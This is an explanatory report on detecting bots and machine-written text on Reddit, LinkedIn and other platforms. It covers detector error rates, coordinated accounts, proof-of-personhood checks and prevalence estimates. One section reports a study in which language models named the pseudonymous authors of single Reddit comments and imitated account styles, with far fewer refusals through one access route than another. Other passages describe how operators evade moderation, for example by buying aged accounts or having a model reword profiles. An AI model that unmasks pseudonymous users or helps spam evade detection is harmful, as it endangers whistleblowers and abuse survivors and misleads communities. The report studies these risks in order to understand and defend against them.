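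The history classifier is too inaccurate to justify bans, even if its published scores are correct. Those scores imply that it caught 89% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans. If 2% of a forum's accounts were bots, only about a quarter of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

An operator can also buy an account with a history. PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations* reports that people already sell aged accounts to users trying to get around platform restrictions, so a proposed minimum age of one year might only raise the price. The privacy feature also lets spammers hide their past activity from members who might have noticed a pattern. Other operators build a history themselves. Mashable reports that moderators described accounts with ordinary-looking posts and replies that mention a brand at well-chosen moments in busy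 threads. Stolen accounts are even harder to detect because their history is real. The useful sign is a sudden change in behavior.

### Accounts that act together

Similarities across a group of accounts can expose them even when each one looks ordinary. Hachyderm, a server on the social network Mastodon, dealt with a wave of spam accounts that all used the display name "Nicole". Their usernames differed, so a filter that checked only usernames would have missed them. Hachyderm's *A Minute from the Moderators* (2025) explains that the accounts also had nearly identical profile text and introduced themselves with the same script in mass private messages.

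An operator can now use a language model to word every profile differently, which removes exact matches between them. Varying what the campaign promotes is harder. Twenty accounts that recommend the same little-known app are suspicious even if each phrases it differently. The same pattern is weaker evidence when the app is popular, because it has many real fans.

Votes can connect accounts that never post. Suppose two members each vote on 200 of a forum's 10,000 threads in a month. If they choose threads independently, they will have about four in common. Sixty would be too many to put down to chance, but the two might share an interest, such as routers, and read only those threads. A platform would also want to check whether the two accounts voted the same way and within minutes of each other. Reddit keeps individual votes private, so only the company can make this comparison. It revokes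 nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*. The figure comes without a method or an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of those votes came from real people.

Other members' reactions to an account are also evidence. Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) showed that people reject friend requests from fake accounts more often than from real ones. The company also looked at how well each recipient tells the two apart, because a rejection from someone who usually accepts real people and rejects fakes is stronger evidence than one from someone who rejects everybody. A forum could similarly give more weight to reports from members whose earlier reports proved correct.

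### Pooling detector scores

A detector that is nearly useless on single comments can work well on whole accounts. On 50-token passages, Binoculars caught 21.6% of machine text while wrongly flagging 5% of human text. Suppose a moderator runs it on 40 comments of that length from each account and suspects any account with seven or more flags. If the flags are independent, a fully human-written account will average two flags, and only 0.34% of such accounts will reach seven. A fully machine-written account will average between eight and nine, and 79% will reach seven. If 2% of accounts are fully machine-written and the rest fully human-written, about 83% of the suspected accounts will be machine-written, compared with 8% for flagged single comments.

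The table shows what happens with less convenient accounts.

| Who writes the 40 comments | Average number of flags | Accounts with seven or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a typical style | 2.0 | 0.34% |
| A person who uses a model for 4 of them | 2.7 | 1.4% |
| A person who uses a model for 20 of them | 5.3 | 27% |
| A model | 8.6 | 79% |
| A person whose style sets off the detector 30% of the time | 12.0 | 98% |

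Pooling an account's comments almost never catches someone who uses a model for one comment in ten. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because this person gets, on average, less than one extra flag compared with someone who never uses a model. The sample-size theorem described earlier has the same limitation.

The last row shows a more worrying case, in which one person in ten has a style that sets off the detector 30% of the time and everyone else sets it off 2.2% of the time. The average false-positive rate is still 5%, so a test on single comments would give the same result. But the moderator would wrongly suspect nearly 10% of human accounts instead of 0.34%, and only about one in seven suspected accounts would be machine-written. Collecting more comments would make this worse, for the reason given earlier.

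A moderator can avoid mistaking a person's style for machine writing by comparing an account's recent comments with its older ones. If the detector flagged the account's comments at the same rate in 2021 as it does now, it is probably reacting to the person's style. A jump from 3% of comments flagged to 20% is much more suspicious, though a change of subject could also cause one. This check doesn't work for accounts too new to have comments from that time.

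### Naming the account behind one comment

Some models can sometimes identify a forum member from a single comment. In their study of whether models can tell human from machine text, Desai and colleagues also gave models one Reddit comment at a time and asked for the username of its author. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of the comments, Claude Opus 5.5 for 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 5%.

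The 1,258 comments came from 870 accounts in 32 subreddits (Reddit's individual forums). All of them date from after September 22, 2026, so Fable, whose knowledge ends in June 2026, could not have memorized them. The researchers removed quoted text and discarded comments that contained the username or linked to a personal page. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the person had posted in the same subreddit between June 2025 and May 2026.

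| Posts and comments in that subreddit | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 correct | Opus 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Accuracy also varied by subreddit. Fable named the author of 79% of comments in r/cpp, a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums to improve their models' coding. Commenters would also be easier to identify in a small forum with a few prolific members, whatever its subject.

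The best predictor of whether a model could name a comment's author was the model's own rating of its familiarity with the account. The researchers showed each model only a username and asked for a rating from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 44% of comments from accounts it rated at least 1.5 on average, and 4% of comments from other accounts. Its ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the others better than their posting activity did (an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.78). For accounts only slightly familiar to Fable, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

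The test used unusually long comments, each with at least 200 words of the author's own text. The researchers chose subreddits likely to have long posts, and most of these subreddits were technical or academic. Prolific members also contributed more comments to the test, and Fable's accuracy falls to 24% when every account counts equally. Its accuracy on short comments in a general-interest forum is unknown and probably much lower.

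Running the model again on the same comment adds little evidence. Over five runs, Fable was right every time on 25% of the comments and wrong every time on 63%. If the runs had been independent, each with a 31% chance of success, it would have been right all five times on 0.3% of the comments and wrong all five times on 16%. Likewise, a moderator who runs the same detector five times on one comment gets much less than five times the evidence.

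#### Whether a comment fits its account

A model that can recognize a member's writing might also detect comments that don't match it, which would help moderators find established members who have started pasting in AI answers. Desai and colleagues did not test this.

A few of their results suggest this. Pangram labeled 28 of the Reddit comments as AI, and the published percentages imply that Fable named none of their authors. Among published peer reviews, Fable named the author for 45% of those that Pangram labeled human and 3.5% of those it labeled AI. But the prompt said that a human had written the text, and reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known to Fable.

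In any case, Fable's failure to recognize a comment's author would be weak evidence that the comment was machine-written. Fable failed to recognize the author of 31% of comments from even the most active members. If it always failed on machine-written comments, and 2% of these members' comments were machine-written, only about 6% of the comments it failed on would be machine-written. Giving the model an account's older comments and asking whether a new one fits might work better, but the experiment did not provide writing samples.

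Someone could also have a model imitate the account. Given only a username and subreddit, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 accounts. The researchers then showed it the comments without the names. It attributed at least one comment to the right account for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had learned well and had identified from real comments, but it rarely succeeded with the others. A model can therefore most easily impersonate the members whose writing is easiest to check.

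#### The threat to pseudonymity

Reddit displays a username beside every comment, so a model that names the username reveals nothing new. The risk is to people who use a second account to discuss an illness or an abusive partner, or who post unsigned text on another site. If they write as they do on their main account, a model might link that writing to it. Desai and colleagues didn't test second accounts, but they warn that linking accounts could expose whistleblowers and survivors of abuse.

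The low average accuracy offers little protection. Across Reddit comments and other public texts, Fable was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%, so someone trying to unmask people could ignore its other answers. Having another model disguise the style reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments only from 17% to 10%. Deleting old comments doesn't remove what models have already learned from them. Fable declined or was blocked on only 14 of the 1,258 comments when the researchers accessed it directly, but on 323 when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

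### What Reddit does

Reddit's rules focus on undeclared automation. Under the March 2026 policy described earlier, Reddit may ask for proof that a person runs a suspicious account, and may restrict the account if it gets none. Chief executive Steve Huffman expects such requests to be rare, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. In a later clarification of its rules, Reddit banned using scripts or AI agents to create accounts but still allowed a single labeled bot. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* also forbids vote manipulation by bots and "mixed use accounts", which a person and a program share.

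Reddit checks accounts before they post anything, looking at "signals right when an account is created," according to a July 2026 statement quoted by Social Media Today. It also uses language models to look for subtle, coordinated patterns of fake activity, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. In the first quarter of 2026, its automated systems caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day. Reddit says users saw 20% less spam as a result, but reports differ on whether that is compared with a year earlier (The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, 2026) or with the previous three months (Engadget).

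Reddit's transparency report for the second half of 2025 counts 2.2 billion posts and comments, or about 12 million a day, so the 25,000 that the systems caught is roughly 0.2% of the daily volume. Moderators removed another 81 million posts and comments over those six months, about 440,000 a day, and automated tools handled more than two-thirds of these removals. Many of the removed posts and comments were merely off-topic or badly formatted. None of these figures measures machine-written text, since people can write spam by hand and Reddit permits comments written with AI.

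The Next Web (2026) reports that Reddit has also begun using language models, through a tool called Rules Hub, to decide whether a post or comment matches the intent of a community's rule. A rule against AI-written comments would presumably still be hard to enforce this way, because the tool would first have to detect them.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

Proof-of-personhood schemes require a user to provide something that software can't easily supply. Reddit's options range from unlocking a phone to showing a government document. The least demanding is a passkey, a login credential that stays on a device and opens with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. In an interview reported in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman said that Face ID or Touch ID "actually just proves there's a person there". World ID, which Reddit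 is also considering, goes further. Its operator scans users' irises so that each person can register only once.

| Check | What it verifies | Privacy cost | How an operator could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey with a face, fingerprint or PIN | Someone unlocked a device | Low, since face and fingerprint data stay on the device | Verify many accounts in turn, then let software run them |
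| World ID | The holder is a distinct person | An outside company scans the person's eyes | Buy or borrow other people's IDs |
| Government ID | A document matches a named person | High, since someone must inspect the document | Use other people's documents |

Huffman considers government ID the least private option and the one he least wants to use, though Reddit may have to support it in places such as the UK and Australia, according to AlternativeTo's *Reddit will start requiring "fishy accounts" to verify*. For the other checks, the company prefers outside services set up so that Reddit would not learn the user's real identity and the service would not learn the username (Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human*). This protects users only as long as both sides keep to the arrangement and neither leaks its records.

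In the Zurich experiment, a researcher was already checking every comment, so the team could also have unlocked a phone for each of its 34 accounts. A limit of one account per person would have been harder to get around, because if Reddit had required a unique ID for every account, the team would have needed 34 people willing to lend theirs. But such a limit would also take away the second accounts that people use for sensitive subjects, and these people have the most to lose from a model that can recognize their writing.

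The checks in the table don't cover how a comment was produced, so a verified member can still paste in answers from ChatGPT. Reddit's sitewide rules allow this.

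## How much machine-written text has been measured on forums and social platforms

Nobody has a record of which comments people wrote with a language model, so researchers estimate the share by running a detector over a large sample. In the broadest estimates, about 1% to 3% of Reddit comments are machine-written. The estimates are higher for the posts that open Reddit discussions. On LinkedIn, one detector flagged 41% of long posts in spring 2026. Nearly all these counts leave out short comments, and the lowest shares are close to the detectors' error rates.

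### Correcting a flagged share

A detector flags some human texts and misses some machine-written ones, so the share it flags differs from the share that machines wrote. If $b$ is the true share, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the flagged share is $q = b\,t + (1-b)\,f$. Solving for the true share gives

$$b = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 3% of a forum's comments, catches 60% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The true share of machine-written comments is then (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 3.4%. With the same 3% flagged, the true share would be zero if the detector wrongly flagged 3% of human comments, and about 5% if it wrongly flagged 0.01%.

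False positives matter much less when the flagged share is large. If a detector with a 60% true-positive rate flags 40% of posts, raising its false-positive rate from 1% to 3% lowers the estimated machine-written share only from 66% to 65%. The true-positive rate has a much larger effect, and raising it to 95% lowers the estimate to about 41%.

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for medical screening tests. It works only if the error rates hold for the texts being counted. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested this by running two methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when few people could have used a language model to write one. A method based on how often certain adjectives appear attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to language models. Pangram, the other method, flagged none. A single false-positive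 rate would have made the review papers look far more machine-written than they were, so Elazar and Antoniak corrected the two groups separately.

If the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the formula to a different kind of classifier, sets such results to zero. That is reasonable for a single estimate, but it would bias an average of many estimates upward, because negative errors would no longer offset positive ones.

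A large relative rise in flagged posts can also be a small absolute one. The detectors in *Beyond speculation* (2025) flagged 0.93% of social media posts from 2021 in a collection of fact-checked claims, and 1.85% of those from 2023. The share doubled, but the 2021 rate alone would account for half of the 2023 flags. If the 2021 flags were all errors and the detectors caught 60% of machine-written posts, the true share in 2023 was about 1.6%.

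### Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024

La Cava and colleagues hand-picked 51 of Reddit's 1,000 largest forums and collected their posts and comments from January 2022 to December 2024. They counted a text as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99, and they excluded texts under 250 tokens (about 190 words). By this strict standard, machine-written text made up only a small share of Reddit as a whole. The table shows the highest monthly share of comments in each of their five groups of forums.

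| Kind of forum | Forum with the highest share | Month | Flagged comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers | February 2023 | 8.46% |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 | 7.69% |
| Information seeking | r/askscience | July 2023 | 6.33% |
| Casual chat | r/funny | May 2023 | 3.13% |
| Discussion | r/politics | September 2023 | 1.28% |

Forums on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth, had very few flagged comments.

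The 51 forums and 36 months gave up to 1,836 monthly figures, and the highest of so many will partly reflect chance. Two of the five peaks also fell in July 2023. That summer, many Reddit communities restricted posting to protest the company's new charges for access to its data, as Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) note in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. If a protest reduced human comments more than machine-written ones, the machine-written share would have risen without any increase in machine-written text.

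Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimated share. La Cava and his co-authors think that people use AI on Reddit more than their figures suggest, which is likely, because such a strict threshold misses a lot of machine text. But a looser threshold also produces more false positives, so it's unclear how many of the extra flags were correct.

#### Flags from before ChatGPT

The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is also the most doubtful, because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues read some of these early comments, found repetitive text that often lacked punctuation, and attributed it to older text-generating programs. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) does describe GPT-2 bots that were especially active on Reddit in late 2020 and early 2021, but they posted mainly in forums set up for them, such as r/SubSimulatorGPT2.

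False positives are at least as plausible an explanation. Fast-DetectGPT gives high scores to very predictable text, such as a teenager's joke post that repeats one phrase fifty times. Subtracting the share of the forum's text that was flagged before ChatGPT would correct for this if such jokes stayed equally common, but their popularity changes over time.

The highest share among top-level posts, 7.53% in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, raises a similar doubt because ChatGPT only came out on November 30 of that year. If members posted at a steady rate and ChatGPT wrote all the flagged posts, it would have written more than a fifth of the forum's long posts in December.

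About 2% of active members wrote all the flagged comments. After the first wave of adoption, the detector flagged roughly a fifth of these members' comments. They may be a small group who regularly use an AI assistant, or people whose writing style triggers false flags. Small comment counts also explain some of the concentration, since a single false flag gives a member with five long comments a flagged share of 20%.

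#### Votes on flagged comments

La Cava and his co-authors also compared the scores of flagged and unflagged comments, where a score is upvotes minus downvotes. They made 102 comparisons, each covering one forum in one month, with at least 50 comments of each kind. They found no consistent difference in 76 comparisons, and in 25 of the other 26, the flagged comments had higher scores.

Ten of those months were in r/relationship_advice. In random pairs of one flagged and one unflagged comment there, the flagged comment would have scored higher about 28 percentage points more often than it scored lower. The researchers measured the size of each difference only in random samples where it was statistically significant, which somewhat exaggerates the differences.

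These results don't show that readers prefer machine-written comments. Flagged comments were longer, averaging 339 words in support forums compared with 265 for unflagged ones. The researchers didn't match comments by length, topic or author, or account for how early they were posted, which affects votes on Reddit. Another seven of the months were in r/teenagers, starting in April 2022, so some flagged comments there were probably human.

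Among top-level posts, flagged posts had significantly lower scores in eight comparisons and significantly higher scores in six. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that flagged articles on the blogging site Medium averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for other articles. The gap remained among authors with similar numbers of followers. Readers of a long article may be less forgiving than readers of a comment, but the two studies also used different detectors.

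### Medium, Quora and Reddit

Sun and colleagues trained their own detector on the output of 12 language models and on human texts that included social media posts from 2018 to 2021. They then ran it on 1.17 million Medium articles, 245,000 answers on the question-and-answer site Quora, and 982,000 Reddit comments. They left out texts shorter than 150 characters (roughly 25 words).

| Platform | Flagged in January 2022 | Flagged at the end of the study | Measured false-positive rate |
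|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 1.82% |
| Quora | 2.06% | about 20% (October 2024) | 1.36% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% |

Quora's share peaked at 38.95% in August 2023 and later fell by almost half, but the paper's abstract mentions only the rise to that peak. Sun and his co-authors suggest that Quora's launch of its chatbot service, Poe, may have caused the rise, and that the share probably fell because many members found that Poe didn't meet their daily needs.

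Correcting for detector errors hardly changes the Medium figure. If the detector caught 97% of machine-written articles, the true share was still about 37%. For Reddit, the correction removes more than half of the flagged share. With the same 97% detection rate and the measured false-positive rate of 1.70%, the estimate is that 0.8% of comments in July 2024 were machine-written. That false-positive rate is probably too high for this sample, because the detector flagged 1.31% of comments from before ChatGPT. Using 1.31% instead raises the estimate to 1.2%. If the detector caught only 60% of machine-written Reddit comments, the two estimates become 1.3% and 1.9%.

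These shares include some AI-assisted text, because the researchers also trained the detector to flag human posts that a model had polished. Their word counts support the contrast between the platforms, since words that models use unusually often became more common on Medium and Quora after ChatGPT's release, but not on Reddit.

### Word use on Stack Exchange

Word counts can reveal a change in a forum's writing without a detector. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". The study covered 3.8 million answers from 2019 to early 2024 on 170 sites of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Liu left out the largest site, Stack Overflow, which would have dominated the results. The site's moderators had banned ChatGPT answers five days after the program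 was released.

From the second quarter of 2023, the words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. To check whether this was ordinary drift, Liu drew up 1,000 lists of other words with similar frequencies. The largest rise for any of those lists was about 7%.

Before ChatGPT, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the 56 words, and a 14% rise in that figure would be about 0.8 percentage points. If half of all machine-written answers contain such a word, models wrote roughly 2% of the answers, not 14%. If only a fifth do, models wrote about 5%. Liu doesn't attempt this conversion, since the data don't record who used a model.

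The rise also varied widely between sites. Liu tested 15 site characteristics, and the best predictor of the rise was how often, before ChatGPT, people had edited answers within 30 days of posting them. The 56 words rose about 29% relative to comparable words on the third of sites with the least editing, but did not rise on the third with the most. Small sites about technology products, such as Magento and Monero, had some of the largest increases, while Skeptics and Role-playing Games had none.

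The same pattern appeared in answers that nobody had edited, so it did not arise simply because editors deleted the telltale words. The pattern depended mainly on how often people revised their own answers. Perhaps people who return to improve an answer are less inclined to paste one from a model, but Liu could not test that.

### Replies that detectors miss

When a detector flags few comments, it can mean that the forum has little machine-written text or that the detector misses most of it. To test detectors, Ibrahim and Zaki had four models write posts from real Reddit titles and replies to real Reddit posts. The detector Fast-DetectGPT separated the models' posts from human ones well, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97. On replies, it reached 0.79 for GPT-4o but only 0.55 to 0.66 for the other three models, which is not much better than guessing. Binoculars, another detector, did better on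 replies, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.94.

La Cava and his co-authors used Fast-DetectGPT, so they may have missed many machine-written replies. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Ibrahim and Zaki accepted texts as short as 200 characters (about 35 words) and used a different small model to compute the scores. Longer comments should be easier to judge.

Ibrahim and Zaki scored 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They wanted to know whether machine-written posts had hidden a decline in human-written ones in practical-advice forums such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. They compared average scores over time rather than flagging individual texts.

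The average score of posts fell slightly in every group of forums, by 0.03 to 0.16 points. If models like the four in the test had written 10% of the later posts and nothing else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.16 to 0.25 points. Something other than machine-written posts must have lowered the scores, such as a change in how people write or in what they post. For example, the share of posts long enough to score rose from 54% to 75% in the advice forums and from 21% to 42% in the hobby forums.

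Because of this drift, Ibrahim and Zaki compare the advice forums with the hobby forums instead of estimating a total share. People in the hobby forums have less reason to turn to a chatbot in place of one another. The machine-written share of posts grew about 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums, but the share of comments showed no extra growth. The comparison leaves out any increase common to both groups, so the total share could be considerably higher than 3%.

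### What users of Pangram's extension saw in 2026

The most recent figures come from Pangram, which released a browser extension in April 2026 that checks social media posts as the user scrolls. In July, according to PPC Land, the company reported on 1,002,627 posts the extension had checked for users who agreed to share their results. The company counted each post once, used version 3.3 of its detector, and excluded posts under 50 words because it considers them too short to classify reliably.

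The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share of posts that Pangram classified as fully machine-written.

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

On Reddit, Pangram classified 11.6% of top-level posts as AI-written and 98.1% of replies as human. After the company adjusted for length, top-level posts were still 5.25 times as likely as replies to be AI-written. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, which kept the platform's overall AI-written share down to 4.4%. On LinkedIn, comments were slightly more likely than posts of the same length to be AI-written.

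Pangram thinks that Reddit's spam rules stop accounts that post replies in bulk but miss people who occasionally post AI-written text. That could explain why so few replies appear machine-written. The detector may also miss more machine-written text in replies than in posts.

The company puts its detector's false-positive rate at 0.01%. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 26 of the roughly 265,000 replies, so nearly all of the 1.9% that it did not classify as human would involve AI. If it caught 60% of such replies, the true share would be about 3.2%. But a false-positive rate measured mostly on longer text may not hold for a 50-word reply. If the rate were 1% and the detector still caught 60%, the estimate would fall to about 1.5%.

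The people who installed the extension are not typical users. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are probably a "lower bound", because people who dislike AI text enough to install a detector are more likely to block or mute those who post it. The figures could also overstate the amount of AI text, since some people may have installed the extension because their feeds were already full of suspicious posts, or because they work in fields such as marketing and technology where colleagues use AI heavily.

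The data describe text that people encountered, which is an advantage over a random sample of pages that nobody reads. But they don't measure how much AI text people read, because a post that one user scrolled past counts as much as one that thousands saw.

Pangram also has a commercial interest in showing that AI text is widespread, because that helps it sell detection. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised $9 million for the company in July. It also reports that Pangram has a partnership with Substack, which had the lowest share of long AI-written posts in Pangram's ranking. 404 Media disclosed that Pangram used to advertise with it. Pangram's detectors have done well in outside tests, so there is no particular reason to think the figures are wrong, but outsiders can't check them without the users' data.

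Originality.ai, a rival company, found an even higher share on LinkedIn. In January 2026, it classified 53.7% of 3,368 long posts as likely AI-written, according to PPC Land. The posts came from only 99 influential profiles, whose owners may be unusually likely to use writing tools or hire people who do. LinkedIn had also built an AI writing tool into the box where members write posts.

LinkedIn reports blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day (Fortune, 2026). Those comments never appeared, so the figure doesn't measure the share of published comments that are machine-written.

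### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Period | Texts | Minimum length | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | 2022–2024 | Comments in 51 Reddit forums | 250 tokens | Fast-DetectGPT, threshold 0.99 | Low overall, with monthly peaks up to 8.46% |
| Sun and colleagues | January 2022–October 2024 (Reddit to July) | Medium articles, Quora answers, Reddit comments | 150 characters | Their own trained classifier | 37%, about 20% and 2.45% flagged at the end |
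| Liu | January 2019–March 2024 | Answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites | None | 56 words that models overuse | Words 14% above trend |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 2021–22 and 2024–25 | Reddit posts and comments | 200 characters | Average detector scores | Posts: 2–3 points more growth in advice forums than hobby forums; comments: no extra growth |
| Pangram, via PPC Land | April–July 2026 | Posts seen by users of its extension | 50 words | Pangram 3.3 | Over 40% of long LinkedIn posts; 11.6% of Reddit's top-level posts; at most 1.9% of its replies |

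The gap between platforms is almost certainly real. Using the same detector on both sites, Sun and his co-authors flagged about 15 times as large a share of text as AI-written on Medium as on Reddit. Pangram also found far more AI text on Medium and LinkedIn than on Reddit. Errors of a percentage point or two can't produce differences that large. Pangram suggests that people are more willing to let AI write for them in professional settings, under their real names, than on casual or anonymous platforms. Reddit's moderators also remove much of the AI text they notice.

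Changes over time are harder to establish. The difference between the 37% that Sun and colleagues found on Medium in 2024 and Pangram's 28% to 31% in 2026 is not good evidence of a decline, because the first figure includes articles that a model had only polished, the second covers only fully machine-written ones, and the samples came from different readers and authors. Pangram's 11.6% for Reddit's top-level posts is well above most of the earlier figures, which may mean that AI use grew quickly or that the extension's users visit forums where it is more common.

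Estimates also differ because some leave out removed posts. Ibrahim and Zaki dropped anything that users had deleted or moderators had removed, and Pangram's users would rarely have seen such posts, but moderators see many of them. This could partly explain why one moderator of r/AmItheAsshole guessed that up to half of submissions involve AI, while La Cava and colleagues found a share of at most 4.16% in any quarter in r/tifu, another forum for personal stories.

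The biggest gap in the evidence is short comments. In Ibrahim and Zaki's samples, fewer than half of the comments in advice forums and only about 27% of those in hobby forums reached 200 characters. Only 24% of the comments that La Cava and colleagues collected reached 250 tokens. If models wrote 2% of the comments with at least 250 tokens, their share of all comments would be about 0.5% with no AI use in shorter comments, and 2% with equal use at every length. The share could be higher still if spammers prefer short comments, as the marketers described earlier might.

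## The Dead Internet Theory compared with measurements of the web

According to the Dead Internet Theory, bots and machine-written text have replaced most human activity online. It began as a conspiracy theory in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In 2026, bots made over half of the requests for web pages on one of the largest networks, and a detector of machine-written text flagged about a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Those figures fit a weaker form of the theory, but they don't show most commenters in a forum thread are bots, and nobody has produced evidence of a plot.

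### What the theory's author claimed

A user called IlluminatiPirate named the theory in a 2021 post on Agora Road, a small discussion forum, building on earlier threads from anonymous message boards. The user complained that the web felt empty compared with the 2000s, and cited a 2018 *New York* magazine article about fake traffic. The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* explains that some YouTube employees feared a moment they called "the Inversion", when fake views would become so common that YouTube's systems would treat bots as genuine and people as fake.

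The thread had more than 360,000 views by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Most people probably heard of the theory through the press, beginning with Kaitlyn Tiffany's September 2021 article in The Atlantic, *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*. One of her examples was a group of Twitter accounts that kept posting small variations on the same line about hating texting. One such tweet received more than 48,000 likes, and some users wondered whether people were behind the accounts. The New Atlantis retells a version in which the takeover happened around 2016 and the reader may be one of only a few people left online.

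The theory combines four claims: that most internet traffic is automated, that machines make most of the content, that most apparent people are bots, and that someone arranged all this to control the public. IlluminatiPirate's post accused the US government of using AI to deceive the whole world. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a count of automated visits doesn't show who wrote the pages, and a detector flagging a text as machine-written doesn't show who posted it or why.

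### Automated traffic

The most quoted traffic figures come from Cloudflare, a company that websites use to speed up their pages and block attacks. In the company report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear state that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network and that over half of internet traffic is now non-human. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had posted a figure of 57.4% on June 3, 2026. According to PPC Land, he had predicted in March that bots would not overtake people until 2027.

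Prince's figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that contains a web page's text and layout. Bots make a much smaller share of all requests. Weiss (2026) reported both shares for the first quarter, and TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) has tracked bots' share of all requests using Cloudflare's data.

| Requests counted | Period | Share made by bots |
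|---|---|---|
| HTML pages | January–March 2026 | over 50% |
| HTML pages | Week ending June 5, 2026 | 57.4% |
| All requests | July–September 2025 | 30.1% |
| All requests | January–March 2026 | 30.5% |
| All requests | April–June 2026 | 33.2% |
| All requests | July–September 2026 | 35.5% |

The two measures differ because a person's browser requests a page's HTML and then its images, fonts and scripts, while a crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, often requests only the HTML. The spring 2026 figures are consistent with each other if human visits generate nearly three times as many requests per page as bot visits do.

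The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of presenting the HTML figure as a fact about the whole internet to sell a service that charges crawlers for access. The criticism that he left out the HTML qualifier is fair, and it also applies to the company's later report. But Cloudflare had published both figures in March, so it was hardly hiding the lower one.

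Bots generated more web traffic than people before June 2026. In Cloudflare's data for 2025, bots unrelated to AI made half of all HTML requests, 7 percentage points more than people did, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025*. The security firm Imperva, using a different sample of sites, attributed 52% of web traffic to bots in 2016. A bot majority is therefore not necessarily a result of language models.

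None of these figures measures who writes the content. A crawler requests a copy of a page and adds nothing to it. If crawlers fetch a forum thread 57 times and people open it 43 times, 57% of the page requests are automated, even if people wrote all 20 comments in the thread. Conversely, bots could write most of a forum's comments while making up a tiny part of its traffic, because a bot needs very few requests to post 20 comments a day.

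Much of the automated traffic comes from companies collecting human writing. Weiss and colleagues attribute 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms for a user is growing faster, but from a very low base. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company HUMAN that this traffic grew by 7,851%, or about 80-fold, in a year. In the same data, training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

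Bot counts are also uncertain. No company sees the whole web, an agent that controls an ordinary browser can pass for a person, and detection systems wrongly block some human visitors.

### Machine-written pages

Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization, measured web content directly in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls made between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. They ran the text of all 490,000 pages through the larger of Pangram's two downloadable detectors.

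The detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. In samples from 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, and about 1% on .edu and .gov. The .gov figure represents only about five pages out of 669, too few to establish whether government sites have changed.

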